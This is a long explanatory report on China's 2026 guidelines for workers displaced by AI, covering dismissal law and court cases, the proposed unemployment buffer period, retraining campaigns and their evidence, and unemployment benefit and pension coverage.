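Mass layoffs are the largest remaining route to lawful dismissal. The New York Times article reported that judges had repeatedly found that replacing people with AI "does not justify mass layoffs", but the three disputes don't establish that. Each concerned one worker and was argued under Article 40. Liu's employer closed a whole department, yet the panel's published reasoning deals only with the "major change" the employer cited. It is still unsettled whether a new AI system counts as a major technological innovation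 under Article 41. It probably would if it transformed a production line or a large department, but might not if the company had only bought a few chatbot subscriptions.

An October 2026 commentary on Huxiu describes the duty to report a mass layoff as a strict approval procedure, but a company that reports its plan under Article 41 does not need permission. Officials could still put pressure on a company that announced 500 job cuts, and the publicity would be unwelcome. The commentary's claim that companies respond by freezing hiring and cutting outsourced staff is more convincing.

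### How much weight does a "typical case" carry?

The Hangzhou court and the Beijing bureau both published their decisions as "typical cases" (典型案例), which courts and government agencies choose to show how they think similar disputes should end. Typical cases do not bind other courts, so a judge in Chengdu could read the Labour Contract Law differently from the judges in Hangzhou. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, nevertheless called his case precedent-setting, and Caixin wrote of a "significant precedent".

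Chinese law has a stronger category, the "guiding cases" of the Supreme People's Court, which lower courts are supposed to follow in similar disputes. None of the three AI disputes appears to have become a guiding case, and the Supreme People's Court does not seem to have issued an interpretation on AI and dismissal.

Typical cases still matter because the Supreme People's Court uses them to convey judicial policy. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*, the court's president, Zhang Jun, prefers them because formal interpretations take longer to write. The Hangzhou case comes from a lower court and carries less authority. It should have the most effect in Hangzhou, where the intermediate court hears appeals from the district courts and can overturn a judge who ignores its view.

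Jiang expects courts to examine whether a major change really occurred, whether the employer negotiated fairly without a large pay cut, and whether it offered training or another post. She also told the New York Times that people had become far more willing to go to court. Hangzhou handled 12,359 labour disputes in 2025, about 62% more than in 2024, according to the intermediate court's white paper. The court reported that a growing number involved AI and big data. However, the overall increase came before the publicity over Zhou, and most of it may have other causes.

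Enforcement is weaker than the law. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told NPR in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) that the state lacks the capacity to enforce its labour laws rigorously and has little interest in doing so. A worker has to bring the case, keep evidence and manage without the salary in the meantime. Zhou had not found a new job more than a year after his dismissal, according to the Huxiu commentary.

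The General Office cited no court ruling in the October guidelines, and no official appears to have presented them as a response to Zhou's case. Wang's May article in China Daily discussed the rulings alongside official plans to assess AI's effect on jobs, but it appeared five months before the guidelines. The closest link is Zhang Ying's prediction that the guidelines will have some influence on how judges weigh cases. If that happens, judges may look more favorably on an employer that gave early notice or tried an unemployment buffer period. But neither step is a ground for dismissal, so even if Zhou's company had given him six months' warning, it would still have needed to prove a major change or get his agreement.

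## What do the guidelines ask of employers who bring in AI?

The General Office asks employers to warn workers before a large AI deployment, to help them change jobs, and to try out an unemployment buffer period. These steps are voluntary, so a company can ignore them without penalty. Most private companies have little reason to do more than the law requires, and warning workers in advance could even hurt them in court.

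These requests are all in the last sentence of task 6. The rest of the task covers where and how fast AI should spread, which is mainly a matter for officials.

### Which jobs should AI take first?

Under task 6, officials are to promote AI first in jobs that are hard to fill or dangerous. In labour-intensive industries, they are to be prudent about its scope, intensity and pace. The General Office doesn't define these terms. For call centres, scope could mean how many use AI, intensity how many of the calls it handles, and pace how quickly both numbers rise.

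Some industries are both labour-intensive and short of workers. Lou Lingtong, who runs a robotics company in Zhejiang, told the Beijing News that clothing firms constantly need new people because workers retire or leave. The Chinese text leaves room for such cases, since the priority applies to posts (岗位) and the caution to industries (行业). An official could therefore subsidise robots that fill a clothing factory's vacancies, but not robots that replace the people still working there. That distinction would be hard to maintain, because a robot that can fill a vacancy can usually also replace workers doing the same job.

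The Renmin University professor wrote in China Education Daily that AI should take on "dirty, dangerous and dull" jobs. The General Office's list leaves out "dull", which protects more existing jobs, because dull work such as answering routine calls and entering data employs many people who would rather keep it.

Private companies that automate with their own money can ignore this order of priority. Officials can influence such companies mainly through subsidies and the projects they select or approve.

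### What the General Office left open

The most natural reading of "unemployment buffer period" is a stretch of time between the warning and the end of the job, in which the worker is still employed and prepares for other work. It could also mean income support after the job has ended. The guidelines leave these questions open:

- How long do the notice and the buffer last? A week would count as advance notice.
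- What does the worker earn in the meantime? This matters a lot to call-centre staff whose pay depends on the number of calls they take, once AI takes most of them.
- What is a "large-scale" deployment? Replacing 200 people surely is, but replacing five of the six people in a small office may not be.
- Who is an "affected" worker? The term could include agency staff, contractors' employees, and people who keep their jobs but lose hours.
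- Who pays?

With so much undefined, a company could call almost anything a buffer. The Beijing News describes Guo, a Japanese-language graduate in Guangdong who worked on subtitles for short dramas sold abroad. At first AI translated and she corrected the text. Then the company had AI do the checking too and cut her job. She negotiated a month to keep working while she looked for another job. If her employer had called that month a buffer period, it would have been doing what the General Office encourages, although the Labour Contract Law already requires a month's notice for some dismissals.

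### Where the idea came from

The earliest known official use of the term "buffer period" is in the package of 19 employment measures that Jiangsu issued in September 2026. It isn't clear who came up with the idea. It got little attention at first, and a long summary of the package that Xinhua Daily published on 10 October didn't mention it.

A related proposal had come up a few months earlier in Changzhou, a city in Jiangsu. According to a June report by The Paper, a Shanghai news site, a member of the city's political advisory body wanted a mechanism to steer vulnerable workers affected by AI into other jobs. The proposal was not about giving those workers time.

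Jiangsu's other idea, a minimum rate of human participation, could be much stronger than a buffer. If the minimum were 30%, a call centre might have to leave three calls in ten to people for as long as the rule lasted. Jiangsu has not published a figure, and the October guidelines contain no such minimum. It is unclear whether the General Office took the buffer period from Jiangsu, because the human resources ministry had promised a national document in January and the two texts may share a source.

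China has run a much larger buffer before. From 1998, state-owned firms that laid off workers had to set up re-employment service centres. Workers could stay with a centre for up to three years while it paid them a living allowance, covered their social insurance and helped them look for work. The state budget, the firm and other sources such as unemployment insurance were each supposed to pay about a third of the cost. Millions of people passed through these centres. The 2026 version has no time limit or funding rule.

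So far, no company or city appears to have run a scheme called an "unemployment buffer period". 刘 and colleagues, writing about Jiangsu in late November, named no participating firm but described something close to a buffer in Suzhou. An assembly worker named Liu kept his production-line job by day and learned to debug robots at night, on a course that officials had brought to the industrial park. He then moved to equipment maintenance, and his pay rose by almost 20%.

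JD.com's retraining plan for couriers is similar but much larger. According to Zhang Ying, the company plans to send the 700,000 workers in batches to more than 120 vocational schools. The training is meant to start before robots take over the deliveries, so the couriers could have years of warning. But Zhang Ying points out that few companies have as much money as JD.com.

### Replacing 200 customer-service staff

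Suppose a company with 1,000 employees plans a mass layoff because it wants an AI system to take over the work of its 200 customer-service agents on 1 September. It is unsettled whether AI counts as a legal ground for a mass layoff, but this example assumes that it does.

| Date | What the law requires | What the General Office encourages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March: the company orders the AI system | No notice yet | Warn the 200 agents and plan a buffer period |
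| March to July | Get an agent's written consent before changing the contract; try such changes before layoffs | Offer training, other posts and help finding work elsewhere |
| By 1 August | Explain the situation to the union or all staff, hear their views and report the plan to the labour authorities | Continue the help |
| 1 September: the layoffs | Pay severance and respect the rules on protected and priority staff | Possibly keep agents on for longer, if the company has chosen a buffer that runs past this date |
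| The next six months | Tell former staff about new hiring and prefer them on equal terms | Nothing specific |

Under the law, the agents get about a month's warning. The General Office would like them to have more, but 1 March is only an example, and a company that told them in July would also be giving advance notice.

A warning in March costs the company little in wages, because it needs the agents until September anyway. Keeping all 200 after the AI system has taken over would cost 1.2 million yuan a month before social insurance, if each earns 6,000 yuan a month. Severance for 200 people with three years' service each comes to 3.6 million yuan, so a three-month buffer after 1 September would double the total cost.

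Early warning can also leave the agents worse off, because someone who finds a new job in May and resigns normally gets no severance. If 80 of the 200 did that, the company would save 1.44 million yuan. A fair buffer scheme would let people leave early and keep their severance, but the guidelines don't mention this.

### Why a company might comply

State-owned companies have the most reason to follow the guidelines, because the governments that received the guidelines also supervise these companies and already use them to pursue employment goals. Jiangsu's September measures, for instance, call for state firms to hire a steadily rising proportion of university graduates.

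Private companies get a small subsidy for avoiding layoffs. China's unemployment insurance scheme refunds part of the previous year's contributions to firms that laid off few or no people. The refund is up to 30% for large firms and up to 60% for smaller ones, and firms can spend it on retraining staff for other posts, Xinhua reported in July. In Jiangxi province, firms with more than 30 insured employees qualify if they laid off no more than 5.5% of them, according to a local report on the 2026 rules.

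This is a weak incentive for the company in the example. Suppose all 1,000 employees earn 6,000 yuan a month and unemployment contributions are 1% of wages. The company then pays 720,000 yuan a year and, as a large firm, could get back at most 216,000. In Jiangxi it would lose that refund if it laid off more than 55 people. But 216,000 yuan is less than a week's wages for the 200 agents. The refund also depends on how many people the company lays off, not on how it treats them beforehand, so giving six months' warning would not increase it.

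Pressure from local officials probably matters more. In its new five-year plan, Jiangsu's government tells officials to track changes in firms' staffing and to report and deal with the risk of large layoffs. It also treats avoiding mass unemployment as a bottom line. A company about to dismiss 200 people can therefore expect a visit from officials who want the layoffs to happen quietly, and it can easily offer them a buffer period. Companies that depend on the local government for land, permits or contracts have more reason to cooperate. Reputation also matters to well-known consumer brands, and Zhang Ying counts it among the reasons for JD.com's plan.

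### Why it might not

The most awkward problem is that the General Office is in effect encouraging employers to write down the reason for dismissal that is most likely to lose them a court case. Courts have ruled against employers who dismissed people because AI could do their jobs, and a letter warning an agent in March that AI will take over in September is good evidence of that motive. Zhang Ying says companies that openly blame AI for job cuts are more likely to lose in court, while those that cite poor performance or a reorganisation can succeed if they follow the procedure.

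A company can reduce this risk by using the buffer to reach agreements with its staff, since an agreed exit doesn't need a legal ground. It can also show a court that it tried to keep people. Zhang Ying advises companies to write a statement of the effects on jobs when they start an AI project, and to keep proof that any retraining took place.

Many companies can avoid dismissals altogether. Bao Chunlei, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security, told the Beijing News that firms may adjust by freezing recruitment or creating fewer new posts. If 40% of the agents in the example left each year and the company stopped hiring, it would have 120 after one year and 72 after two, without anyone needing a warning or a buffer. If the agents worked for a contractor, the company could let the service contract lapse and leave the contractor to deal with them.

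Competition also discourages a company from paying for a buffer when its rivals don't. A firm that keeps 200 people for an extra three months has higher costs than a rival that lets them go at once. Wang Yan and Wu Yijun, researchers at Boston University, wrote in Yicai that cutting labour can make sense for a single firm but puts pressure on employment when many do it. They suggest studying a social-insurance levy on firms that replace workers with AI on a large scale, with rewards for those that move staff to other posts. Caixin reported in June that the economist Jiang Xiaojuan had already proposed exploring a tax or compensation fee on AI replacement. Unlike encouragement, a levy would put rivals under the same rule, but it would be hard to design because officials would have to decide which job losses AI had caused.

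### Reactions since publication

Most of the public comment on the buffer period has come from academics and lawyers. Yang Fuwei, a law professor at Southwest University, told the Beijing News that companies should place affected workers through consultation, transfers and training, and must not use a transfer to force someone to resign. The danger with "help in changing jobs" is that a company could offer a post so unattractive that the worker quits and loses severance. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University wants training to run alongside the introduction of AI, so that as many people as possible can stay with their employer.

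Employers have said little. JD.com has publicised moving customer-service staff into new posts, but that programme began well before October. Neither the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the country's only legal union federation, nor any large employers' association appears to have taken a public position on how long a buffer should last or who should pay for it. The unions' silence is a pity, since a union that a company consults before a mass layoff could ask for a buffer then.

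### Does caution cost productivity?

Slowing AI in labour-intensive industries keeps prices higher than necessary when a machine could do the work more cheaply, and it keeps people in jobs when they could be producing something else. Many of these industries also have thin margins and foreign competitors. A clothing factory that automates too slowly may lose its orders to Vietnam, and its workers would then lose their jobs anyway.

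Defenders of task 6 reply that it spreads the adjustment over time. Shen Wei argued in China Youth Daily that choosing the order and timing of AI adoption keeps the shock from being too concentrated and does not restrict innovation. Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, told Beijing Daily that if the change is gradual, workers can move to other industries or learn new skills, and the risks stay manageable. The Renmin professor in China Education Daily argued that unchecked displacement would cause unbearable unemployment and so create resistance to AI.

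The reply is convincing where a local job market can absorb a few people at a time but not many at once. If the company in the example let 20 agents go on 1 September and another 20 each month until all had left, each agent would compete with far fewer former colleagues for each vacancy. The last group would stay nine months longer than planned. The company would pay a one-off 5.4 million yuan in extra wages, less whatever it saved by running the AI system on a smaller scale at first, while the savings from AI continue for years.

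But if the agents get no training and no other employer is hiring, nine more months of taking calls would leave the last 20 agents about as badly off as the first.

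## How would displaced workers be retrained and placed in new jobs?

Displaced workers would mostly take short subsidised courses and look for work through public job centres, as unemployed people in China already do. The General Office wants more of the courses to teach AI skills and the job centres to use AI, but it did not give workers a right to retraining. Studies from China and the United States suggest that retraining helps some people, mainly where employers are hiring. Nobody appears to have measured whether China's current training campaign gets people into jobs they would not otherwise have found.

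### New university subjects

Task 8 is aimed more at students than at displaced workers. The General Office encourages universities and vocational schools to add AI subjects faster than usual and to offer more "micro-majors", short sets of courses that students take alongside their main subject. It also wants leading technology companies to help design courses, train teachers and upgrade equipment, and it wants students to spend time in firms and engineers to teach in schools.

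Much of this work began before the guidelines. In March 2025 China's Ministry of Education launched a programme to set up at least 1,000 micro-majors and 1,000 vocational courses. The ministry's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), issued jointly with four other agencies, aims to make AI a basic course at universities. It also calls for a national data platform to forecast which graduates employers will need. These forecasts would help officials decide which subjects to expand.

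Full degrees respond slowly to the job market because a university usually waits most of a year for approval of a new subject, and its first students graduate four years after they enrol. The first 35 universities to offer AI degrees got approval in 2019, so most of their first students graduated in 2023, after ChatGPT had changed the field. This delay may partly explain the weak link the ShanghaiTech team found between the popularity of subjects and changes in hiring. Micro-majors are quicker to set up, but the forecasting platform would have to predict demand about five years ahead to be much use for degrees.

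### Ten million training places a year

Task 9 relies on a national campaign called "Skills Light the Way Forward" (技能照亮前程). The human resources and finance ministries launched it in March 2025, and it runs until the end of 2027. China Central Television reported at the launch that its main target groups include rural migrants, unemployed graduates and registered unemployed people. Officials are supposed to find out which jobs employers need to fill, train people for them, test the trainees and then help them find work.

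The human resources ministry aims to provide 10 million subsidised training places a year until 2030, according to *每年1000万人次！职业技能培训有补贴，好消息别错过* (人力资源和社会保障部, 2026), which it published four days after the guidelines. *前三季度 超800万人次接受补贴性培训* (邱, 2026) reports that the ministry is on course to meet its 2026 goal.

| Period | Subsidised training places |
|---|---|
| 2016–2020, total | nearly 100 million |
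| 2025 | over 11 million |
| 2026, goal | over 10 million |
| January–September 2026 | over 8 million |
| 2026–2030, goal | 10 million a year |

The 2026 goal of ten million training places is slightly below the 2025 result and about half the annual average for 2016–2020, when the government put 100 billion yuan from the unemployment insurance fund into training, according to the national training plan of 2021. People's Daily reported the goal in March, seven months before the guidelines. The figures count places, so someone who takes two courses counts twice. The number of people who receive training could therefore be well below the 30 million reported in *New guideline aims to impart skills training to 30m people by 2027* (Cheng, 2025).

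The guidelines are more likely to change what training courses teach than how many there are. The General Office tells local governments to keep digital courses in line with the AI job market and encourages young people, migrant workers and the unemployed to take them. It also calls for more free online courses. Jiangsu had already provided 258,000 places on AI courses by late November 2026, according to *今年江苏累计开展政府补贴性培训65万人次* (黄, 2026). The province subsidises training in 524 trades and has put almost 3,600 courses online.

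Some of the AI courses are short. Shanghai's course for "AI promotion officers" lasts 40 hours, at most half of it online, according to the Beijing News. That is enough time to learn to use some AI tools, but hardly enough to learn a new trade.

Officials also have an incentive to fill places and issue certificates whether or not anyone gets a job. *今年河南育系统拟完成职业技能培训超40万人次* (张, 2026) reports that each vocational school and college in Henan province must provide training places equal to at least 60% of its graduates that year, and certificates equal to at least 30%. It mentions no quota for trainees who find work. A school could meet both targets by teaching its own students skills that local employers don't need.

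Joint training with employers is more promising. The government promotes groups of firms and schools that it calls "skills ecosystem chains". Under a 2025 opinion from eight central agencies, firms provide jobs, standards and experienced workers to teach, schools provide students and teachers, and the government provides policy and services. By the end of September 2026 there were 379 chains with 3,190 firms, and they had trained people 280,000 times, equal to only 3.5% of the subsidised training places in the first nine months of the year.

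### A shoe-factory machinist loses her job

Chinese shoe factories are automating cutting, stitching and gluing, and Yuan Zhenshan expects older workers with a single skill to struggle if they lose their jobs. Suppose a 45-year-old woman from rural Guizhou earns 6,000 yuan a month stitching shoes in Fujian, a province on the south-east coast. Her factory installs AI-guided stitching machines and no longer needs her.

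Task 12 of the guidelines covers career guidance, training, job recommendations and start-up support for "eligible" workers affected by AI. The General Office didn't define "eligible" or explain how workers would show that AI had displaced them.

In Fujian, a displaced worker probably wouldn't have to show that she lost her job to AI to get retraining. The Fujian Department of Human Resources and Social Security's *福建省“技能照亮前程”培训行动实施方案（2025-2027年）* (2025) opens subsidised training to rural migrants and registered unemployed people, regardless of why they lost their last job. This is sensible, because a machinist can't easily prove whether she lost her job to AI, to an ordinary machine or to a fall in orders.

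A migrant who loses her job and her insurance in Shanghai might get no training subsidy. The city's 2025 subsidy rules cover registered unemployed people whose household registration is in Shanghai. They cover people registered elsewhere only if they have a job in the city, pay into its insurance as flexible workers or are about to graduate from a school there. The migrant would have qualified for a subsidised course while she was still employed, which is a good reason to start training before a layoff.

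Next she needs a course. Each June, Fujian officials publish a list of the skills in demand and the approved training providers. Suppose she can choose between AI training, elder care and machine maintenance. For one group of courses in priority industries, Fujian's human resources department requires at least 20 class hours and a certificate at the end. Twenty hours is half a working week, so a course that only met the minimum would be unlikely to train a machinist as a maintenance technician.

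The city of Wuxi, in Jiangsu, lets each person use the training subsidy at most three times, and only once for the same trade and level, so a worker who chooses the wrong course loses one of those chances. The subsidy pays for the course but not for lost wages. Workers with the right insurance can draw unemployment benefit, but many migrant workers don't have it. Without benefit or savings, a worker may have to skip the course and take the first job she can find.

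Fujian's plan gives the work of placing trainees in jobs to public job centres, recruitment agencies, services for migrant workers and local markets for casual labour, with help from the training provider. Under the rules for the priority courses, providers receive a bonus of 600 yuan for each trainee who finds work. This gives them a reason to care about jobs, but the easiest way to earn the bonus is to enrol people who would have found work anyway. Providers therefore have less reason to enrol someone like a 45-year-old who has only ever stitched shoes.

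No employer has to hire her, and many Chinese employers prefer people under 35. If she gives up and goes home to Guizhou, she will have to start again with the job centres there. The province's employment plan, reproduced in 贵州广播电视台's *2026年贵州计划完成职业技能培训30万人次* (2026), offers care training for older workers and subsidised public posts for people who struggle to find other work.

Elder care may be the machinist's most realistic option. 黄 describes a woman in Yangzhou, Jiangsu, who lived on odd jobs until she took evening classes in care work and got a job at a nearby centre, which raised her income by just over 3,000 yuan a month. That was a clear gain for someone without a steady wage, but the machinist might earn less in the same job than she did in the factory.

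### AI in the job centre

Tasks 10 and 11 are meant to make job centres better at finding displaced workers. Task 10's automated matching of people to policies follows an approach known as "policies find people" (政策找人). For example, if a factory stopped paying a worker's social insurance, the system could detect this and send her a list of free courses nearby.

This would be useful because people often don't know what they can claim, but it would work best for those with complete official records. If the factory had never insured her, nothing would change in the database when she lost her job.

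The General Office wants to upgrade three national systems for finding vacancies: a database of employment information, a job site for students and a public job site called "China Employment". It also encourages private recruitment companies to develop language models for job seekers, automated interviews and training in virtual reality. Better matching can shorten a job search and show a machinist openings she wouldn't have thought of, but it helps much less when 500 people are looking for 50 suitable jobs. A system that learns from past hiring could also rank the machinist low because of her age.

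### Does retraining work?

Evidence on the current Chinese campaign is weak. 黄 reports the most favourable figure, from Shuyang, a county in Jiangsu, where 82% of people who took subsidised training were in work. But there is no comparison with similar people who didn't train. Subsidised courses in China are also open to people who already have jobs, so 82% would be unimpressive if many of the trainees were employed when they enrolled.

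Benu Bidani and colleagues studied workers laid off from China's state sector in the 1990s, comparing those who retrained with those who didn't. Retraining helped people find jobs in Wuhan but had little effect in Shenyang, a north-eastern city of heavy industry. The study is too old to predict the effects of an AI course, but it is a good reason not to assume that the same programme will work everywhere.

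Officials could easily run a better test of the current campaign. When a course has more applicants than places, they could admit people by lottery and, a year later, compare the jobs and wages of those admitted with those of the applicants turned away. The human resources ministry is already planning electronic training records, which would make the comparison cheap.

The American data are much better, although the findings are mixed. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) matched about 108,000 periods of training on the main federal programme between 2012 and 2023 with similar job seekers who got only help with their search. Trainees from jobs highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than the comparison group.

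Those who trained for another AI-intensive job gained about $1,040, which was 29% less than those who trained for more general work. In a revised version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for people from highly exposed jobs had grown from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute it mainly to moves into work less exposed to AI.

Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about the same programme. Using 23 million records from 2017 onwards, they found that 45% of participants returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. Older participants did worse. The true results are probably weaker than reported, because the success measure leaves out people who had no job afterwards.

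These findings conflict less than they seem to, because only about 5% of the people in Jacobs and Canedy's data received any training, while Hyman and colleagues looked at the people who did train. Most of the others in Jacobs and Canedy's data got lighter help, such as career advice. But people who sign up for training may be more determined than those who don't, and matching can't fully correct for that. Randomised trials do deal with this problem, and the ones Jacobs and Canedy cite found no statistically significant gains in employment or earnings from earlier federal programmes. Some of the $1,470 is therefore probably due to who chose to train.

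China also can't count on the $3,000 gains. Hyman and colleagues found the largest gains when American employers were desperate for staff, which Chinese employers in 2026 are not. However, an earlier review they cite, covering more than 200 evaluations, found signs that job programmes work better when unemployment is high.

### What if there are no vacancies, or AI learns the new skill too?

Training can't help much if there are too few jobs. If ten machinists train for one maintenance post, nine will still be out of work. The State Council's five-year employment plan calls the mismatch between workers and jobs the main problem in the labour market, and training is the obvious remedy for a mismatch. But weak demand is also part of the problem, and training workers doesn't increase employers' orders.

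The new skills may also become outdated. According to PwC, required skills are changing twice as fast in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, and basic data labelling shows how quickly an AI job can be automated. This is a serious problem for task 9, which steers unemployed people towards AI courses. The American results suggest that many of them would do better to move away from work that AI can do.

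Defenders of retraining argue that it works better when it prepares people for jobs similar to their old ones or for existing vacancies. There is decent evidence for this, at least for existing vacancies. Jacobs and Canedy found the best results among apprentices, who train with an employer. Randomised trials of American programmes that teach skills for particular local industries also found substantial earnings gains. However, these programmes screen their applicants and mostly serve low-paid workers, not older people who have lost a long-held job.

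Some Chinese schemes link training to jobs. In Huzhou, Zhejiang province, officials design free courses around local firms' needs, and people who pass can start work, China Central Television reported. A company that wants to lead a skills chain in Shenzhen must show that the chain can offer at least 300 jobs, according to the Beijing News. In Tiantai, an employment assessment found that one project would need AI modelling skills that local people lacked, so officials began working out how to train them.

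Under programmes like these, a firm that needs staff may accept a subsidy for training it would have paid for anyway. That is still a better use of public money than funding certificates no employer asked for. Such programmes would also help the machinist if a nearby factory wanted people to run and repair stitching machines, since she already knows how a good seam should look. But if one technician can look after the machines that replaced ten machinists, the other nine will have to find a different kind of work, perhaps in elder care.

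## What income and rights do workers have when AI changes or ends their job?

A worker who loses an insured job to AI can usually claim unemployment benefit, which is about 2,100 yuan a month in a city such as Chengdu and lasts up to two years. Only about one in five of China's urban unemployed receives it. In the October guidelines, the General Office left the benefit unchanged, but offered platform workers better access to pensions and injury cover and promised action against abusive algorithms. Almost nothing in the guidelines would move money from firms that gain from AI to the workers it harms.

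### Who can claim unemployment benefit

Employers and employees both pay into unemployment insurance. Together they normally contribute 1% of wages, or 60 yuan a month for someone who earns 6,000, and the split varies by province.

Under the Social Insurance Law, workers can draw unemployment benefits if they and their employer have contributed for at least a year, they did not leave by choice, and they have registered as unemployed and are looking for a job. The same conditions apply whether the job ended because of AI, a fall in orders or a bankruptcy.

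An exit agreement counts as involuntary if the employer proposed it, so written proof of who proposed it is useful. Someone who simply resigns gets neither unemployment benefit nor severance. In the earlier example of 200 customer-service agents, this would apply to an agent who heard the news in March and quit to look for work.

| Total contributions | Longest benefit period |
|---|---|
| 1 year to under 5 years | 12 months |
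| 5 years to under 10 years | 18 months |
| 10 years or more | 24 months |

These are ceilings, and a province may give only a few months to someone with one year of contributions. Because the ceilings rise in steps, timing can matter. The bookkeeper who lost her job after four years and seven months has a ceiling of 12 months, but five more months in work would have raised it to 18. An unemployment buffer period could be worth more to her than the wages she earned during it, but only if her employer kept her insured throughout.

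### What the benefit is worth in Chengdu

Provinces set unemployment benefits, usually above the local subsistence allowance and below the minimum wage, as Caixin reported in June. The amount does not depend on the worker's previous wage. Sichuan pays 90% of the local minimum wage, up from 80%, according to 金融界's *每收入100元就要花掉97.4元，失业保险基金紧平衡成常态，谁最受影响？* (2026). In Chengdu, the provincial capital, the minimum wage set in January 2025 is 2,330 yuan a month, so the benefit is 2,097 yuan.

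| Monthly wage before the job ended | Share replaced by 2,097 yuan |
|---|---|
| 5,075 yuan (average migrant worker, 2025) | 41% |
| 5,790 yuan (average urban private-sector wage, 2024) | 36% |
| 10,343 yuan (average wage at state, foreign-owned and other non-private employers, 2024) | 20% |
| 25,000 yuan (Zhou, the quality assurance supervisor in Hangzhou) | 8% |

The averages are national ones, so the shares are only approximate for Chengdu. The migrant workers' figure comes from 国家统计局, the statistics bureau.

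A flat benefit replaces a larger share of a low wage than of a high one, so it helps workers laid off from a clothing factory more than those laid off from a software company. The ShanghaiTech team found that hiring for work exposed to AI fell most steeply in jobs paying 5,000–8,000 yuan a month. The Chengdu benefit would replace 26% to 42% of those wages.

The fund also pays recipients' contributions to employees' health insurance. Including these, it spent 161.6 billion yuan on the unemployed in 2025, and 5.57 million people were drawing benefits at the end of the year, according to 财新网's *2025年失业保险发放1616亿元保生活待遇 同比增长超30%* (2026). That is about 2,400 yuan a month per person, so Chengdu's benefit is not unusually low.

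### Who falls outside the scheme

The scheme had about 230 million members at the end of 2021, 249 million at the end of 2025 and 251 million at the end of September 2026. The 2025 figure was equal to a little over half of the 475 million people the statistics bureau counted in urban employment at the end of that year.

The share of unemployed people who receive benefit is much lower. The average surveyed unemployment rate of 5.2% in 2025 implies about 26 million unemployed people in towns and cities, and the 5.57 million recipients are 21% of that. Some of the others had resigned, had never worked or had used up their entitlement. The number of recipients rose by 20.3% in 2025 while the unemployment rate hardly changed. More insured people may have lost their jobs, or more of those entitled to benefit may have claimed it, but neither would show whether AI was a cause.

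New graduates have not paid into unemployment insurance, so they cannot claim unemployment benefits. The insurance fund instead subsidizes firms that hire them, so graduates who find no job get nothing from it. Guangming Daily reported in July that a firm can get up to 1,500 yuan for hiring a recent graduate or a registered unemployed person aged 16–24 if it signs a contract and pays three months of social insurance. The fund spent 1.7 billion yuan on this subsidy in 2025, enough for about 1.1 million hires at the full rate.

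Many migrant workers also lack unemployment insurance, although the law entitles them to join on the same terms as other workers. The statistics bureau counted 301 million migrant workers in 2025. The human resources ministry counted 49 million with unemployment insurance in 2017, about 17% of migrant workers at the time. Coverage has probably improved since, but construction and workshop employers who never sign contracts rarely pay contributions. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, the economist Cai calls for changes to both social welfare and household registration for similar reasons.

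The remaining support is the subsistence allowance, which averaged 832 yuan a month in cities in 2025. It depends on the whole household's income, so a laid-off designer whose husband has a job would normally get nothing. In its June employment plan, the State Council also promised that at least one member of any jobless household would find work.

Flexible workers are the largest group left out, at more than 200 million people by the usual official estimate. They have no employer to share the contribution, and it is hard to tell when they are unemployed. For example, a freelance translator who loses 60% of her orders to AI still has some work. If she could claim benefit whenever orders were slow, the scheme would need some way to check whether she had lost work or chosen to work less.

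Zhang Weidong, a social-security researcher at Nanjing University, has proposed separate rules for migrant, flexible and platform workers. The rules would set who pays, on what income, and what the platforms must do. Zhang would let local governments run pilots where national rules aren't ready, according to Legal Daily. A committee of the National People's Congress has been studying changes to the Social Insurance Law since 2025. The General Office did not announce such a pilot in the guidelines, although it could have done so without waiting for a new law.

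### Could the fund pay more?

China's unemployment insurance fund ran a deficit of 9.13 billion yuan in 2025, when benefit payments rose sharply and low contribution rates held back its income, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Unemployment Insurance Fund Posts Deficit as Benefit Payments Jump* (2026). In the first eight months of 2026, it spent 97.4% of its income. It still has more than 300 billion yuan in reserve, but provincial funds hold that money, and a rich province cannot simply transfer its surplus to a poor one.

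Much of the strain on the unemployment insurance fund is a policy choice. Temporary cuts to the contribution rate saved employers 187.4 billion yuan in 2025, more than the fund spent on the unemployed. There is a case for the cuts, because higher contributions would make people more expensive to employ and AI slightly more attractive by comparison. But one or two per cent of wages is unlikely to decide whether a firm automates a call centre.

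The refunds to firms that avoid layoffs, which cost the fund 33.6 billion yuan in 2025, are harder to defend. Tang Jue of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, whose team studied listed companies, told 金融界 that the refunds do very little to reduce layoffs. Most go to firms that were not going to cut many jobs anyway, and the sums are too small to change what the others do. Firms can also improve their reported layoff rate by changing how many people they insure. Tang suggests reducing or ending the refunds and spending the money on the unemployed. At 2,400 yuan a month, 33.6 billion yuan would support another 1.17 million people for a year.

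Covering flexible workers might not ruin the fund. Actuarial work at Wuhan University, which 金融界 also cites, projects that the fund will run a deficit every year from 2044 if flexible workers stay outside it, because its spending would grow much faster than its income. But new members would also make claims, and flexible workers may lose their income more often than staff on contracts.

### A pension and injury cover for flexible workers

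In task 14, the General Office encourages flexible and platform workers to join the urban employees' pension scheme. The alternative is the scheme for urban and rural residents, which pays an average of about 260 yuan a month, according to Guo Shuqing, a former head of China's banking regulator. That is too little to live on in a city. At the end of 2025, the employees' scheme had 547 million members and the residents' scheme had 529 million.

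Cost discourages flexible workers from joining the employees' pension scheme. An employee pays 8% of wages and the employer adds 16%, but a flexible worker normally pays the full contribution of 20%, on a chosen income of at least 60% of the provincial average wage. If that average is 7,500 yuan a month, the minimum contribution is 20% of 4,500 yuan, or 900 yuan a month. A laid-off designer who now earns 5,000 yuan a month from freelance work would pay at least 18% of her income and get nothing back until she retires. Encouragement alone won't persuade many people in her position to join, and the guidelines don't subsidize the contribution. Requiring platforms to pay part of it would help far more.

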